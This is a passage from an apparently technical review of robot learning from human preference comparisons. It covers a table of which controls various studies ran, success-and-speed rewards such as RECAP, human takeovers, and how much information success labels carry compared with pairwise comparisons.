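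Making the simulated annotator more lifelike doesn't solve this. Kadokawa and colleagues used their test with five people to decide when their simulated annotator should answer "can't decide". This makes their estimate of the number of questions more realistic, but the annotator's answers are still based on a list of target values.

The table shows which controls the main studies ran. "Base alone" includes imitation when a method starts from demonstrations, and "further engineering" includes automated editing.

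| Study | Who gave the labels | Base alone | Comparisons alone | Further engineering | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Scripted teacher; five volunteers in one test | Yes | Yes | No | Franka arm, trained in simulation |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Scripted teacher | Yes, kept close to a reference policy | Yes | No | None |
| DemPref | Program; 15 people | Yes | With simulated users only | No | Fetch arm |
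| T-REX | Ground-truth reward; online workers in one test | Imitation | No | No | None |
| ICPL | Program; five volunteers | Yes | Yes | Automated | None |
| CoRe | Language model | Yes | Yes | Automated | UR5 arms, trained in simulation |
| Clark and colleagues | Scripted teacher; five people | Yes | Yes | Users' requests in words | Four-legged robot |
| Merk and colleagues | Engineered reward; one person | No base | Yes | No | Quadrotor, trained in simulation |
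| Torne and colleagues | People | Imitation | Yes, overall comparisons | No | Franka arm |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Simulated annotator | No | No | No | ANYmal, trained in simulation |

Clark and colleagues came closest to running all three controls with human labels, and found that comparisons helped. But their users adjusted only five parameters and had no sliders. None of these studies gave an engineer as much time and as many training runs as the comparisons used, then asked independent people to judge both robots. That experiment would test the fifth premise directly. It would be practical for a drone or a walking robot, since the drone study needed only one annotator for an afternoon.

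### Where real robots get their rewards

Much of the literature on correcting robot rewards with human comparisons assumes that a program can measure the state of the task. Cao and colleagues could measure it on a real arm because they attached a printed marker to a cube and tracked it with an external camera. Without such equipment, a robot can't easily measure the distance from a plate to its place on the table, let alone how neatly it has folded a pair of shorts.

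Researchers who train real robots therefore often use simpler signals. Torne and colleagues' review of recent work describes systems that learn from labels of success or failure, such as SERL, a software package for training physical robots. Other systems use models such as Robometer to estimate progress from video. RECAP, a 2025 method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines success with speed. It uses labels of success or failure and the time remaining to train a network to predict a run's outcome, then signals to the policy which actions improved the prediction.

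Torne and colleagues built a version of this for their simulated tasks. A run loses 1 point for each step and another 100 points at the end if it fails. If the network predicts −60 before an action and −40 after it, the action appears to have brought the robot 20 steps closer to finishing. If the gripper then loses the object, the prediction might drop to −120.

This reward is easy to provide and requires no formula for the task, but it gives the same score to a gentle placement and a rough one that takes equally long. If the rough one is faster, it scores higher. Robometer has a similar gap because it gives all successful demonstrations the same final score. Rewards for current robots therefore often omit how the robot carried out a successful run, which people can compare. Torne and colleagues tested comparisons as a replacement for success-based rewards. Adding comparisons to a reward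 for success and speed would more directly test whether they can correct an existing reward.

Human takeovers are another alternative. They provide more information than comparisons and improved the robot in the insertion experiment by Xia and colleagues. If a skilled operator is already supervising the robot, takeovers are probably the better way to correct failures. Comparisons are more useful when the viewer can't operate the robot or when both runs succeeded.

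Comparisons can add more to a success label as the robot improves. A success label provides up to 1 bit of information when half of all runs succeed, 0.47 bits when 90% do and 0.08 bits when 99% do. A comparison of two successful runs can still provide up to 1 bit. When Torne and colleagues trained a robot to fold shorts, people first judged whether each fold had happened. Once folding was reliable, they paid more attention to wrinkles and final alignment, which a success label might not have covered.
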